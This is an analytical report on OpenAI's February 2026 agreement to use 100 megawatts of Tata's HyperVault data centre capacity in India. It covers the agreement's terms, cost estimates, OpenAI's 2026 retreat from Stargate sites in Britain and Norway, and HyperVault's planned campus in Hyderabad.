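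On 9 October, an analyst asked TCS whether it had an arrangement with a group "like a Stargate", as an investor or tenant. Seksaria answered that TCS was talking to several possible financial partners, and did not name any customer.

Eight weeks later, on 4 December, Kanchwala's (2025) *OpenAI, TCS In Advanced Talks For Landmark AI Partnership In India* relayed an Economic Times report that OpenAI and TCS were in advanced negotiations and that OpenAI's earlier talks with Reliance had stalled over commercial terms. Outlook Business' *OpenAI in Advanced Talks with TCS to Bring “Stargate” Compute to India* reported that OpenAI wanted to lease at least 500 megawatts from HyperVault and that the companies might announce a deal by the end of the year.

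Such a lease would have filled half of HyperVault's planned gigawatt and given lenders a large contract to rely on. It would also have made HyperVault dependent on one young company, which Tata executives were reportedly trying to avoid by talking to several AI customers. There was no sign that OpenAI would buy a stake. The agreement the companies announced in February 2026 began with 100 megawatts, a fifth of the reported amount and the size of HyperVault's smallest planned phase.

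## The agreement of February 2026

OpenAI announced the agreement on 18 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, as the main part of an initiative called OpenAI for India. Tata Group (2026) published its own release a day later. The companies did not publish a contract, so these two short announcements are the main evidence of what they agreed. Both give an initial capacity of 100 megawatts, but they differ on much of the rest.

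| Subject | OpenAI, 18 February | Tata Group, 19 February |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Growth to 1 GW | "potential to scale" | "an option to scale" |
| OpenAI's role | First customer of HyperVault | Partner in developing AI infrastructure |
| Stargate | Part of "our global Stargate initiative" | No mention |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | "Hundreds of thousands" of TCS staff to start with | "Several thousand" Tata Group staff |
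| Joint selling | No specific plan | To companies in India and abroad |
| Training | Professional certifications, with TCS taking part | Programmes for at least one million young Indians |

### The first 100 megawatts

OpenAI wrote that it "will become the first customer" of HyperVault. This is firmer than its wording for Norway and Australia in 2025, when it expressed only interest or an intention. Tata does not call OpenAI a customer in its release, but writes that TCS will build the 100 megawatts under a "multi-year partnership" with OpenAI. Together, the texts mean that TCS will build the capacity and OpenAI will use it.

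Neither text contains the words "lease" or "binding". Aker, by contrast, had told the Oslo stock exchange that Microsoft's agreement at Narvik was binding, and had given its length and value. TCS is also listed, but its release includes none of those details.

The best evidence of a real commitment came two months later, when TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, described the OpenAI deal as "a committed capacity of 100 MW" in the *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call* (2026). Her description fits TCS's rule of building only for firm demand. It does not settle whether OpenAI must pay for space it never uses, which is what a lender would most want to know. OpenAI's commitment is probably genuine but subject to conditions, such as a suitable site and a delivery date. HyperVault had not named a location in February, and few tenants would sign an unconditional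 lease without knowing where the building would be.

Subramanian also told investors that demand was settling at 100 to 200 megawatts per customer, which puts OpenAI at the bottom of the range. The larger figure the press reported in December may have become part of the possible expansion.

### The other 900 megawatts

The phrase "potential to scale" does not commit either party to anything. An "option" normally gives one party the right, but not the obligation, to make the other go ahead on terms they have already agreed.

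If OpenAI holds such a right, HyperVault must keep land and power available for a tenant who may never ask for them. If TCS holds it, TCS could build more and make OpenAI take the space, but OpenAI would be unlikely to describe such a heavy obligation as "potential". The companies may also have used the word loosely, in which case both would have to agree again before any expansion.

Neither announcement names the holder of the expansion option, a deadline or a price, and TCS's later wording doesn't clarify these terms. The company's Japanese version of the release, published in March, describes the capacity as expandable to 1 gigawatt in future. On the April call, Subramanian called the expansion an "option" in her prepared remarks and an "opportunity" when answering a question.

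OpenAI may not have a firm right to the whole gigawatt. HyperVault planned to build only 1 gigawatt, so an exclusive option on all of it would have left nothing for other customers. Yet Subramanian said TCS was having "similar conversations" with other AI developers and with hyperscalers. To supply any of them, TCS would have to build more than it had planned or let OpenAI's right lapse when another customer was ready to sign.

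Reserving that much capacity would also be a serious commitment for TCS, because by its own cost estimate the buildings for another 900 megawatts would cost $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion, excluding chips. It is therefore safer to treat 100 megawatts as the size of the agreement and 1 gigawatt as its upper limit.

### Whether Indian spending counts towards the $500 billion

OpenAI calls the Indian capacity part of Stargate, but in 2025 it had counted only American sites towards the $500 billion, and the Indian agreement did not change this. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published ten weeks after the Delhi summit, describes the January 2025 commitment as 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI had already passed that target by signing contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule*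 (2026), which also calls Stargate a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data centre plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) treats the $500 billion project as seven American locations.

The money for India would also come from different investors, with TCS, TPG and their lenders paying for the building. On the October investor call, Nanda put the cost of a liquid-cooled AI data centre at about ₹45 crore per megawatt, excluding interest during construction. At that rate, the first phase would cost ₹4,500 crore, or about $500 million. This is somewhat less than the $600 million to $700 million implied by TCS's estimate for a full gigawatt.

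The chips would cost far more, $2 billion to $3 billion based on Epoch AI's figures for American prices. TCS expected its clients to supply the chips. If that applies to this agreement, OpenAI or a company working with it would have to pay for them.

$0.5 billion to $0.7 billion for the building + $2 billion to $3 billion for the chips = $2.5 billion to $3.7 billion

Even if OpenAI counted all of this, it would come to less than 1% of $500 billion.

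OpenAI itself may pay only rent. To earn the return Seksaria expected from each phase, HyperVault would have to make roughly $100 million a year, after running costs, from a $600 million building. This is a rough estimate based on TCS's general plans, and the price OpenAI negotiated could be quite different.

Press reports nevertheless linked the 100 megawatts to the $500 billion. Vengattil (2026), in *India's Tata signs up OpenAI as customer for data centre business*, placed the 100 megawatts within Stargate and called Stargate a $500 billion initiative, without adding that the money was for the United States. He attributed the link with Stargate to "the companies", although it does not appear in Tata's release. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Becomes First Customer of TCS Data Centre Business* went further, describing a $500 billion programme to build data centres "globally". A reader could easily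 conclude that India was about to receive a share of the money.

An Indian official had called for just that in 2025. The February agreement makes OpenAI a tenant, so India receives rent but not necessarily investment. OpenAI would spend billions there only if it bought the chips itself.

Tata did not explain why it left Stargate out. Its version of Altman's statement also omits the words "democratic AI is adopted at scale", which appear in OpenAI's version. One plausible reason is commercial, since TCS also wanted to rent HyperVault's space to OpenAI's competitors, which might not want to move into a building that carried an OpenAI brand.

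### What the companies did not disclose

Knowles (2026), in *Tata & OpenAI forge major AI partnership for India*, pointed out that the companies did not disclose the financial terms, site, construction timetable or technology suppliers. They called the agreement "multi-year" but did not give its exact length.

The length of the lease affects whether its income will cover the cost of construction. At roughly $100 million a year, a five-year lease would bring in $500 million, which might not be enough, while a fifteen-year lease would bring in $1.5 billion. In October, Saluja had asked whether TCS expected contracts of nine years with a six-year renewal, or three periods of six years. Seksaria answered only that they would be long-term and that nothing was final.

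TCS estimated that construction would take 18 months once land was available, so the timetable depends on the site, which the February announcements did not name. HyperVault announced a campus in Hyderabad that September, but The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026) does not mention OpenAI in connection with it.

Of the unknowns, ownership of the chips involves the most money. OpenAI could buy them, or a cloud company could buy them and rent the computing power to OpenAI, as Oracle does at Abilene. TCS could also own them, under the kind of separate arrangement it had left open for an anchor customer, which would raise its first-phase cost from well under $1 billion to between $2.5 billion and $3.7 billion.

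In the same quarter, TCS agreed to work with the chipmaker AMD, a possible supplier, on AI capacity in India using AMD's Helios system, which combines chips, servers and networking in a single rack. TCS listed the AMD and OpenAI agreements one after the other in April but did not connect them, so there is no good reason to assume that OpenAI's Indian capacity will run on AMD chips.

### Inference or training

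OpenAI wrote that the site would let its most advanced models "run securely in India", with lower latency, for "mission-critical and government workloads", while meeting requirements on data residency, security and compliance. These purposes suggest that the site is intended for inference.

Latency, the delay before a user gets a response, matters when a model is answering users but not during a training run that lasts weeks. Data residency matters most to customers with sensitive documents, such as banks and ministries.

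Residency is the stronger of the two reasons, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi cannot satisfy a customer whose data must stay in India. Delhi, Mumbai and Bengaluru all lie within the 2,000 miles that OpenAI expected that site to serve. A signal can travel 2,000 miles and back through a straight optical fibre in a little over 30 milliseconds. Real routes are slower, but a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer, so most users would barely notice the extra delay. Voice conversations would benefit more from a data centre in India.

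The agreement doesn't rule out training. In December, Outlook Business had reported that OpenAI wanted capacity both to train and to deploy models, and Tata's release refers only to "next-generation AI workloads", which could mean either. The design of the buildings doesn't settle the question either. On the October call, Saluja suggested that TCS would need racks averaging 240 kilowatts only if customers planned to train large models. Nanda agreed that TCS wanted that market, and said international AI companies had shown early demand of this kind. But Sathe said the same infrastructure should support training or inference, and that customers would decide.

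The first phase is a twelfth the size of the Abilene site, so OpenAI is unlikely to choose it for training its largest models. It could still run smaller training jobs there on chips left idle while Indian users are asleep.

### ChatGPT licences, joint selling and training

The agreement also makes Tata a customer for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for large organisations, but the two companies described the purchase very differently. Tata wrote in its release that "several thousand" employees across the group "will get access". OpenAI wrote that Tata "plans to deploy" it across its workforce over several years, starting with "hundreds of thousands" of employees at TCS.

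Both statements can be true if Tata has bought a few thousand licences and hopes to buy many more. The statement with the smaller number is worded more firmly. TCS had 584,519 employees at the end of March 2026, so even 200,000 licences would cover about a third of them. News reports repeated whichever figure their source had used. Knowles gave several thousand, while Vengattil gave hundreds of thousands.

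TCS will also use Codex, which OpenAI said was intended to "standardize" software development across teams. That would be a large change at a company that sells programming. The two companies will develop AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, for particular industries. TCS will also install OpenAI's products for its clients around the world, and access to those clients could eventually be worth more to OpenAI than the licences.

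The training plans are less definite. TCS will be the first organisation outside the United States to take part in OpenAI Certifications, a scheme that tests practical AI skills. TCS and the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit, also aim to improve the livelihoods of at least one million young Indians. Knowles noted that they did not explain how they would measure this.

Some parts of OpenAI for India did not involve Tata. OpenAI promised more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences to Indian educational institutions and planned new offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru.

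### Do the purchases depend on each other?

If Tata bought licences in order to win OpenAI as a tenant, part of each company's new revenue would be the other's new cost. For licence revenue to match an assumed rent of $100 million a year, OpenAI would have to earn $500 a year from each of 200,000 users, or an implausible $20,000 from each of 5,000. At the scale given in Tata's release, the licences could cover only a small part of the rent.

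TCS presents the two sides as connected. In its annual results statement, it called its investment in HyperVault "a catalyst" for the partnership with OpenAI. Subramanian described "360-degree partnerships" in which an AI company rents space from TCS, sells it software, and works with it to develop products and find clients. In July, TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026) recorded Krithivasan's claim that HyperVault's partnerships had "enabled two very large IT services deals", though he did not name the clients. If he was right, the deals partly answer analysts who had doubted that data centres would help TCS sell anything else.

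OpenAI had made a similar deal in the United States six weeks before the Delhi summit. It signed a 1.2-gigawatt lease with SB Energy, which in turn became "a major customer" for OpenAI's models and ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also invested $500 million in SB Energy, whereas neither February announcement mentions an OpenAI investment in HyperVault.

Still, companies can negotiate two deals together without making either a condition of the other. In July, TCS announced 50,000 Claude licences and a joint sales campaign with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, but no data centre lease, which suggests that TCS does not buy licences only from its tenants. Timing was another reason to keep the contracts separate, because Tata's staff could start using ChatGPT at once, while OpenAI could not move into a data centre that TCS had not started building. Each deal probably made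 the other easier to reach, but neither company has announced any term that would cancel the licences if the data centre failed, or the reverse.

### The first reactions

TCS shares rose about 2% on 19 February. Raj (2026) reported in *TCS partners with OpenAI to build AI infrastructure; stock up 2%* that the price had risen from ₹2,694.60 to ₹2,744.80 by mid-morning, and Outlook Business later reported a price of ₹2,748. Investors were also buying shares in other Indian IT companies that day, so the agreement may explain only part of the gain. TCS shares had fallen nearly 15% in the previous month, and the rise recovered about a ninth of that loss.

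Vengattil called the deal "a major boost for TCS", and it gave HyperVault the tenant it had lacked in October. For TCS as a whole, the immediate income is small, since rent of $100 million a year would be about 0.3% of its $30 billion in annual revenue. Most brokerages had left the data centres out of their growth forecasts when TCS first announced them, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. A first phase of this size gave them little reason to change those forecasts.

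Analysts showed the same lack of urgency on the April results call, TCS's first since the agreement. They asked about wages, profit margins and whether AI would reduce demand for IT services. Yogesh Aggarwal of HSBC asked about partnerships with AI companies, "especially Anthropic", and it was Subramanian who brought up OpenAI's 100 megawatts. Nobody asked what OpenAI would pay, for how long, or who held the option.

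## OpenAI cuts back in Britain and Norway and changes how it obtains capacity, 2026

Seven weeks after announcing the Indian agreement, OpenAI paused Stargate UK. Five days later, Microsoft took over Norwegian capacity that OpenAI had planned to use. OpenAI does not appear to have broken a contract in either country, since it had only offered to "explore" buying capacity in Britain and had signed nothing in Norway. But in the same year it raised its forecast for computing spending and signed a far larger lease in Ohio.

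### The pause in Britain

OpenAI confirmed the pause on 9 April 2026, after Politico had reported it. OpenAI said it would proceed once "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, but gave no date (Bergen, *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK data centre citing energy costs*). It still intended to supply ChatGPT for British public services.

The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) puts the British industrial electricity price at more than four times that in the United States, Norway, Sweden or Finland, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. The first 8,000 GPUs would have needed about 17 megawatts. The power to run them all year would cost about $10 million at an illustrative American price of $70 per megawatt-hour, and about $42 million at four times that price. Renting the computing power would cost around $220 million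 a year at the rate implied by OpenAI's contract with Oracle, so British electricity would have raised the bill by about a seventh. That is a good reason not to put work in Britain that could run anywhere, but Stargate UK was meant for customers who needed a British site, and some of them might have paid the difference.

The grid may have been a bigger obstacle than the price. The Next Web reports that requests for connections rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, and that data centres accounted for an estimated 75 gigawatts of the queue. A developer can put up a building in 18 to 24 months but may wait three to eight years for a connection.

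OpenAI's complaint about regulation was mostly about copyright. The government had planned to let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. After protests from musicians and other artists, it adopted a holding position in late March that barred open access to them, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Copyright does not explain the pause well, because it mainly affects training, and Stargate UK was meant mainly for running finished models. The Next Web suggests that owning infrastructure in Britain could still expose OpenAI to British copyright claims. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that citing regulation was "laughable" because the rest of Europe had similar copyright disputes.

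McMahon and Kleinman pointed out in the BBC article *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation* that neither problem was new. The war in Iran had raised energy costs, but British prices were already well above American ones when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025.

OpenAI's finances had changed more. Bergen, writing for Bloomberg, linked the pause to an effort to limit spending before a share listing. OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, in March and had also dropped the expansion of its Abilene campus. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told Computer Weekly that the listing probably mattered and that OpenAI might also be putting pressure on ministers. The direct saving was small for a company that had just raised $122 billion. OpenAI may have cared more about not having to explain an open-ended foreign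 project to new shareholders.

The project does not appear to have restarted since. In April, Computer Weekly found no construction or planning applications to add to the about 35 megawatts of data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the one site OpenAI had named. In July, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). Google was to rent London capacity that OpenAI's decision had left free, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). It is unclear how much of that capacity had been meant for Stargate UK, which OpenAI had planned mainly for north-east England.

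### Microsoft takes the Norwegian capacity

On 14 April Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs at Narvik in 2027, on top of its earlier $6.2 billion agreement there. The next day, Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks about capacity at the same campus but had not reached an agreement. According to Quartz (2026), a source told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted about half of the 230 megawatts. Half would be 115 megawatts, slightly more than the first phase in India.

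OpenAI denied that it was leaving Norway. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "moving ahead with our plans" there and would obtain computing power through Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI had promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Norwegian capacity bought from Microsoft counts towards that commitment, while a contract with Nscale would have come on top of it. Buying from Microsoft could therefore suit OpenAI even if Microsoft charged more. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) also gives cost as the reason. OpenAI did not say how much Norwegian capacity it would use or when.

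High energy prices cannot explain this decision, since electricity at Narvik is cheap. OpenAI declined to comment when ITPro asked whether its concerns about Britain also applied to Norway. The name Stargate Norway also seemed to be no longer in use.

Nscale lost little by the change. In March it had absorbed its joint venture with Aker, and Aker had become its largest shareholder. In May, a month after Microsoft's new commitment, lenders including DNB and Nordea agreed to provide $790 million for the campus. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $790M Financing for Microsoft-Backed Norway AI Campus* (2026) adds that the loan could double to pay for another 115 megawatts.

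By September the builder, Hent, had contracts for three buildings at Narvik totalling 100 megawatts and expected to finish them in 2027. OpenAI has not revived its plan to rent directly from Nscale. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still calls OpenAI a customer of the site, but this is probably true only through Microsoft.

### Spending targets and Stargate's total

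The British and Norwegian decisions came soon after OpenAI had lowered its spending plans. It had once spoken of $1.4 trillion for infrastructure, but in February it told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030, which The Decoder describes as a more concrete forecast. In July, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase to $750 billion. The Financial Times later obtained a July presentation that put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

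| When OpenAI gave the figure | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | $1.4 trillion | Broad infrastructure promise |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Computing to 2030 |
| July 2026, as Hess reported | About $750 billion | Computing to 2030 |
| July 2026 presentation | About $856 billion | Computing and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

The last figure is 43% above February's, but part of the increase may come from counting infrastructure as well as computing. The same presentation put the cash OpenAI would consume by the end of 2030 at $278 billion, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. Spending can rise while cash losses fall if revenue grows, and Stan also notes that partners finance much of the construction. The plan relies on OpenAI's expectation that its revenue will grow nearly tenfold, from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

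OpenAI does not seem to have published a new total for Stargate. As of December 2026, the official figures are still $500 billion and 10 gigawatts, both for the United States. OpenAI had already signed contracts for more than 10 gigawatts by the spring, and the Ohio lease in August added a maximum of about 8 more. The total under contract is therefore about 18 gigawatts, most of it unbuilt.

The closest figure to a current dollar total comes from AIStockWire, a small tracking service. Its *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI computing contracts in November, at face value and including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never reach. About $300 billion of this is the Stargate contract with Oracle and $250 billion is OpenAI's commitment to Azure, so the total covers more than Stargate. Most of these contracts have no published cancellation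 terms. The Indian agreement has no published price, so it presumably adds nothing to the total.

### Has OpenAI stopped building its own sites?

Several accounts of 2026 describe OpenAI as turning from building data centres to renting from cloud companies. Compute Forecast's *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts*, for example, says the company moved away from relying mainly on Stargate and made more use of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But OpenAI was already renting from Oracle, a Stargate partner, at Abilene, so the change is less clear than these accounts suggest.

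OpenAI also started to build more for itself in 2026. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the $30 billion campus in Georgia is the first that OpenAI designed and led. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that on 5 November OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future American campuses that it "owns and operates". The promise suggests that OpenAI plans to own some campuses, not only rent them.

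OpenAI now seems to obtain capacity in different ways in different places. It leads or leases very large campuses in the United States, where one project can supply gigawatts. In Norway, it preferred to get a hundred megawatts through a cloud company it already had a contract with. OpenAI has not announced this as a policy, and its direct agreement for 100 megawatts in India does not fit the pattern.

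### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

The 20-year lease in Ohio best shows that OpenAI needs other companies' money. Deutscher describes a 10-gigawatt campus, while Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) gives roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Both figures can be right if the larger one includes cooling and electrical losses. The first 800 megawatts should be in use by 2028.

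The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for the whole project, but then reduced the proposal to less than $120 billion and limited it to the first phase, about half the capacity (cited in Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The final guarantee covers up to $105 billion of lease and power payments, according to Constantin, who cites an Axios account of a securities filing. Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*).

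If the guarantee runs for the full lease, it gives a rough price for the buildings and power:

$105 billion ÷ 4.25 gigawatts ÷ 20 years = about $1.2 billion per gigawatt a year

This is far too little to include the chips. It is close to the $1 billion per gigawatt implied by the estimate of $100 million a year for HyperVault's first 100 megawatts, although that estimate excludes electricity. The Ohio agreement therefore gives the estimate some support.

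Patrizio considers two explanations for the smaller guarantee. Nvidia may have doubted OpenAI, or Nvidia's shareholders may have disliked the risk. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, favoured the second and thought Nvidia had taken on too much by itself. The terms fit his view, since Nvidia still guaranteed $105 billion and left the financing of the rest for later. However, SB Energy had wanted more than OpenAI's promise.

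### New people in charge

Stargate's leadership also changed. Peter Hoeschele, who had been central to the programme, left for Meta earlier in 2026 with two colleagues. Sachin Katti, who had come from Intel, took over Stargate in March, according to a Data Center Dynamics report that Constantin cites. In August OpenAI confirmed that Chris Malone, its head of data centres since March 2025, had left too. Compute Forecast found no public evidence that Malone's departure was connected to the planned listing.

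On 14 October Bloomberg reported that Uday Ruddarraju would replace Katti and run both computing and infrastructure. Ruddarraju had managed infrastructure at Elon Musk's xAI, including a training run on 100,000 GPUs, before joining OpenAI in July 2025. Katti would stay as an adviser, and the business leaders who had worked under Katti would keep their jobs.

Katti and Ruddarraju took charge after OpenAI had announced the Indian agreement. A new head can't simply cancel a binding lease, but can decide how hard to push for an expansion that OpenAI isn't obliged to take. Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that the new job would require more time on commercial matters, which Katti had handled.

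### Retreat or a change of method

Keegan (2026), in *OpenAI pulls out of Stargate Norway, hands data center off to Microsoft*, describes Norway as the third part of Stargate that OpenAI had abandoned, after the Abilene expansion and Britain. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which summarises a report by Data Center Knowledge, attributes the smaller plan at Abilene to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. The need for Nvidia's guarantee also suggests that OpenAI had promised more than it could easily finance.

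Katti gave a different explanation for Abilene, writing in a post quoted by Fortune that OpenAI had considered expanding the campus but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", and that more than half a dozen American sites were under development. This explanation served OpenAI's interests, but later events mostly support it. By July OpenAI's spending forecast was well above February's, and in August the company leased far more capacity in Ohio than it had given up in Texas, Britain and Norway. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm cited by ServerNews, saw no fundamental problem with Stargate but expected financing to be the main difficulty.

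Overall, OpenAI is therefore better described as changing how it obtains computing capacity than as retreating, although Stargate has retreated in Europe. OpenAI has no known direct contract for either of the two European sites that carried the Stargate name, and Constantin writes that Europe is "barely in the portfolio" that Ruddarraju took over.

### What this means for a landlord such as HyperVault

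If OpenAI is retreating from smaller foreign sites, HyperVault's first phase is at risk, because it is about the size of the capacity OpenAI gave up at Narvik. The wording about expansion is also similar to that in Norway, where OpenAI had mentioned an option to take more capacity. But TCS has told investors that the 100 megawatts in India are committed, and no one said that of OpenAI's share of Narvik.

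If OpenAI has only changed how it obtains capacity, a tenancy in India is more plausible, because another company would pay for the building. But a direct landlord could lose OpenAI's business to Microsoft and other cloud companies. OpenAI has committed to spend very large sums with them on computing, and some of them could supply it from India. It might prefer to use up those commitments, as it did in Norway. A lease of the kind TCS planned would also require OpenAI to provide more than the Norwegian deal would have, because HyperVault expected tenants to bring their own chips, whereas Nscale was to supply them at Narvik.

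HyperVault could still do well if a cloud company rented its building and sold the computing power to OpenAI. Its lenders might prefer Microsoft to OpenAI as the tenant. Nscale had this option because Microsoft was already a customer at Narvik. HyperVault would be in a harder position if OpenAI left before another large tenant had signed.

Signing a hyperscaler doesn't guarantee that a landlord will fill its data centre. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's delayed site at Loughton, where it would have been the anchor tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*. In November it also declined an option to more than double another Nscale contract, Seglsten (2026) reported in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*. OpenAI could also decline the other 900 megawatts in India. TCS builds only for committed tenants, but this doesn't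 protect it from a tenant leaving a delayed site, as Microsoft did at Loughton, so HyperVault also has to finish on time.

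## HyperVault's site in Hyderabad, September to December 2026

HyperVault had a customer from the February agreement, but its site was not announced for more than six months. On 5 September 2026, TCS said that HyperVault had "secured" 264 acres (just over a square kilometre) in Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana, for an AI campus of up to 1 gigawatt. HyperVault and its partners expected to invest up to ₹70,000 crore ($7.41 billion, as converted by Reuters) and would build in phases as customers asked for capacity.

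The site is in Bharat Future City, a planned new city south of Hyderabad. The Pioneer's *Tata group to build 1GW AI data centre campus in Hyderabad* (2026) traces the project to a meeting in Davos in January between Telangana's chief minister, A Revanth Reddy, and N Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata's parent company. Telangana competed with five other states for the project. Talks about the site therefore began about a month before OpenAI announced its agreement with TCS.

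It is unclear how firm these plans are. "Secured" could mean that HyperVault has bought the land, leased it or received it from the state. Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026) describes the agreement with the state as a memorandum of understanding. Stan (2026), in *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad*, wrote that TCS and its partners "have committed" the money, but TCS gave the figure only as an expected maximum. The ₹18,000 crore that TCS and TPG had already promised HyperVault would cover about a quarter of that amount.

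### Will OpenAI's 100 megawatts be in Hyderabad?

TCS has not said. It named no customer in the September release, writing only that the campus would serve "frontier AI companies and hyperscalers".

TCS has named OpenAI as a tenant of HyperVault, but has not named it as a tenant of the Hyderabad campus. TCS's annual report, published in May, described OpenAI as an anchor customer for HyperVault's first 100-megawatt phase, according to INDmoney's *TCS's ₹70,000 Crore AI Data Centre Bet*. Tata's February release had called OpenAI only a partner. The annual report's description is consistent with Subramanian's statement in April that the 100 megawatts were committed.

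Hyderabad is the most likely location for OpenAI's data centre, because it is the only site HyperVault has announced and OpenAI is the only customer TCS has named for the first phase. But HyperVault had also looked at land around four other cities. It now plans a total capacity "in excess of one gigawatt", more than the Hyderabad campus would hold, so it may build elsewhere too.

TCS told investors little about the project in the second half of the year. On the July results call, Krithivasan mentioned HyperVault once, for its help in winning IT services contracts. No executive mentioned OpenAI or the 100 megawatts, and no analyst asked about either, according to TCS's transcript. The Indian IT company HCLTech, by contrast, focused its July call on AI infrastructure and a new data centre plan, Outlook Business reported.

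TCS published its next results on 8 October, a month after the Hyderabad announcement. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion*, reports that TCS's AI services had reached annualised revenue of $3.1 billion. Managers said they were still prioritising investment and would not predict when it would peak. The article does not mention HyperVault or OpenAI, although a short news report could easily leave out a passing remark. HyperVault had no land to announce in July, so the silence then is not in itself a bad sign, but investors have heard little about OpenAI's capacity since the spring.

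### What ₹70,000 crore would pay for

The September figure gives a cost for each megawatt:

₹70,000 crore ÷ 1,000 megawatts = ₹70 crore, or about $7.4 million

At that rate, OpenAI's 100 megawatts would cost about ₹7,000 crore, or $740 million. The rate is 56% higher than the ₹45 crore per megawatt that Nanda, who now runs HyperVault, gave investors in October 2025. The two figures probably cover different things. Nanda's covered only construction and excluded interest, while TCS described the ₹70,000 crore as the cost "to build and manage" the campus, which could include some running costs.

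The rupee's fall explains part of the increase. A dollar cost about ₹88.8 in October 2025 and ₹94.5 in September 2026, and HyperVault will presumably import some of its equipment. In dollars, the new figure is only slightly above TCS's earlier range of $6 billion to $7 billion. It is well above the $5 billion that analysts at Jefferies had suggested, according to Reuters (2025).

None of these sums can include the chips. At Epoch AI's American prices, $7.4 billion would build and fully equip only about 170 to 250 megawatts. The ₹70,000 crore is consistent with the cost of land, buildings, power equipment and cooling for a gigawatt, which is what TCS had said it would provide.

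At Epoch AI's rate, computing hardware for the whole campus would cost $30 billion if the full advertised gigawatt is for computers. If the gigawatt also covers cooling, HyperVault's planned efficiency would leave 770 to 800 megawatts for computers, and the hardware would cost $23 billion to $24 billion.

| Cost | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling, from TCS's figure | $0.74 billion | $7.4 billion |
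| Chips and other computing hardware, from Epoch AI's figure | $2.3 billion to $3 billion | $23 billion to $30 billion |
| Total | $3.0 billion to $3.7 billion | $30 billion to $37 billion |

Whoever buys the hardware will therefore spend three to four times as much as HyperVault. TCS could just about afford the hardware for the first phase. It had $5.3 billion in invested funds at the end of June, and chips for 100 megawatts would take roughly half of that. But Nanda wanted to master the buildings before considering chips, so TCS is unlikely to buy them at the start.

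A cloud company seems more likely than OpenAI to buy them, because OpenAI already rents much of its computing power and renting here would avoid an upfront payment of $2 billion or more. On TCS's October 2025 investor call, Seksaria also left open the possibility of a partner that would bring both technology and equity, perhaps a chipmaker. No company has confirmed any of these arrangements.

### Racks above 160 kilowatts

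Chandrasekaran told shareholders in the annual report that TCS would build "India's first AI-focused data centre", with more than 160 kilowatts per rack, according to Rediff's *How TCS Is Building The 'Infrastructure Of Intelligence'* (2026). By September, Nanda was citing more than 170 kilowatts, according to The News Minute's *‘This decade is one of AI’*. Both figures are lower than the 240-kilowatt average Nanda gave in 2025, but they may be minimums.

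Almost all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat, so a 170-kilowatt rack gives off as much heat as about 100 domestic fan heaters in a space the size of a wardrobe. Fans would have to push more than 9,000 litres of air through the rack every second to remove that heat if the air warmed by 15°C. The air would move at about 25 kilometres an hour across the front of the rack, and faster in the narrow gaps between components. Less than 3 litres of water a second would remove the same heat with the same rise in temperature, because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air.

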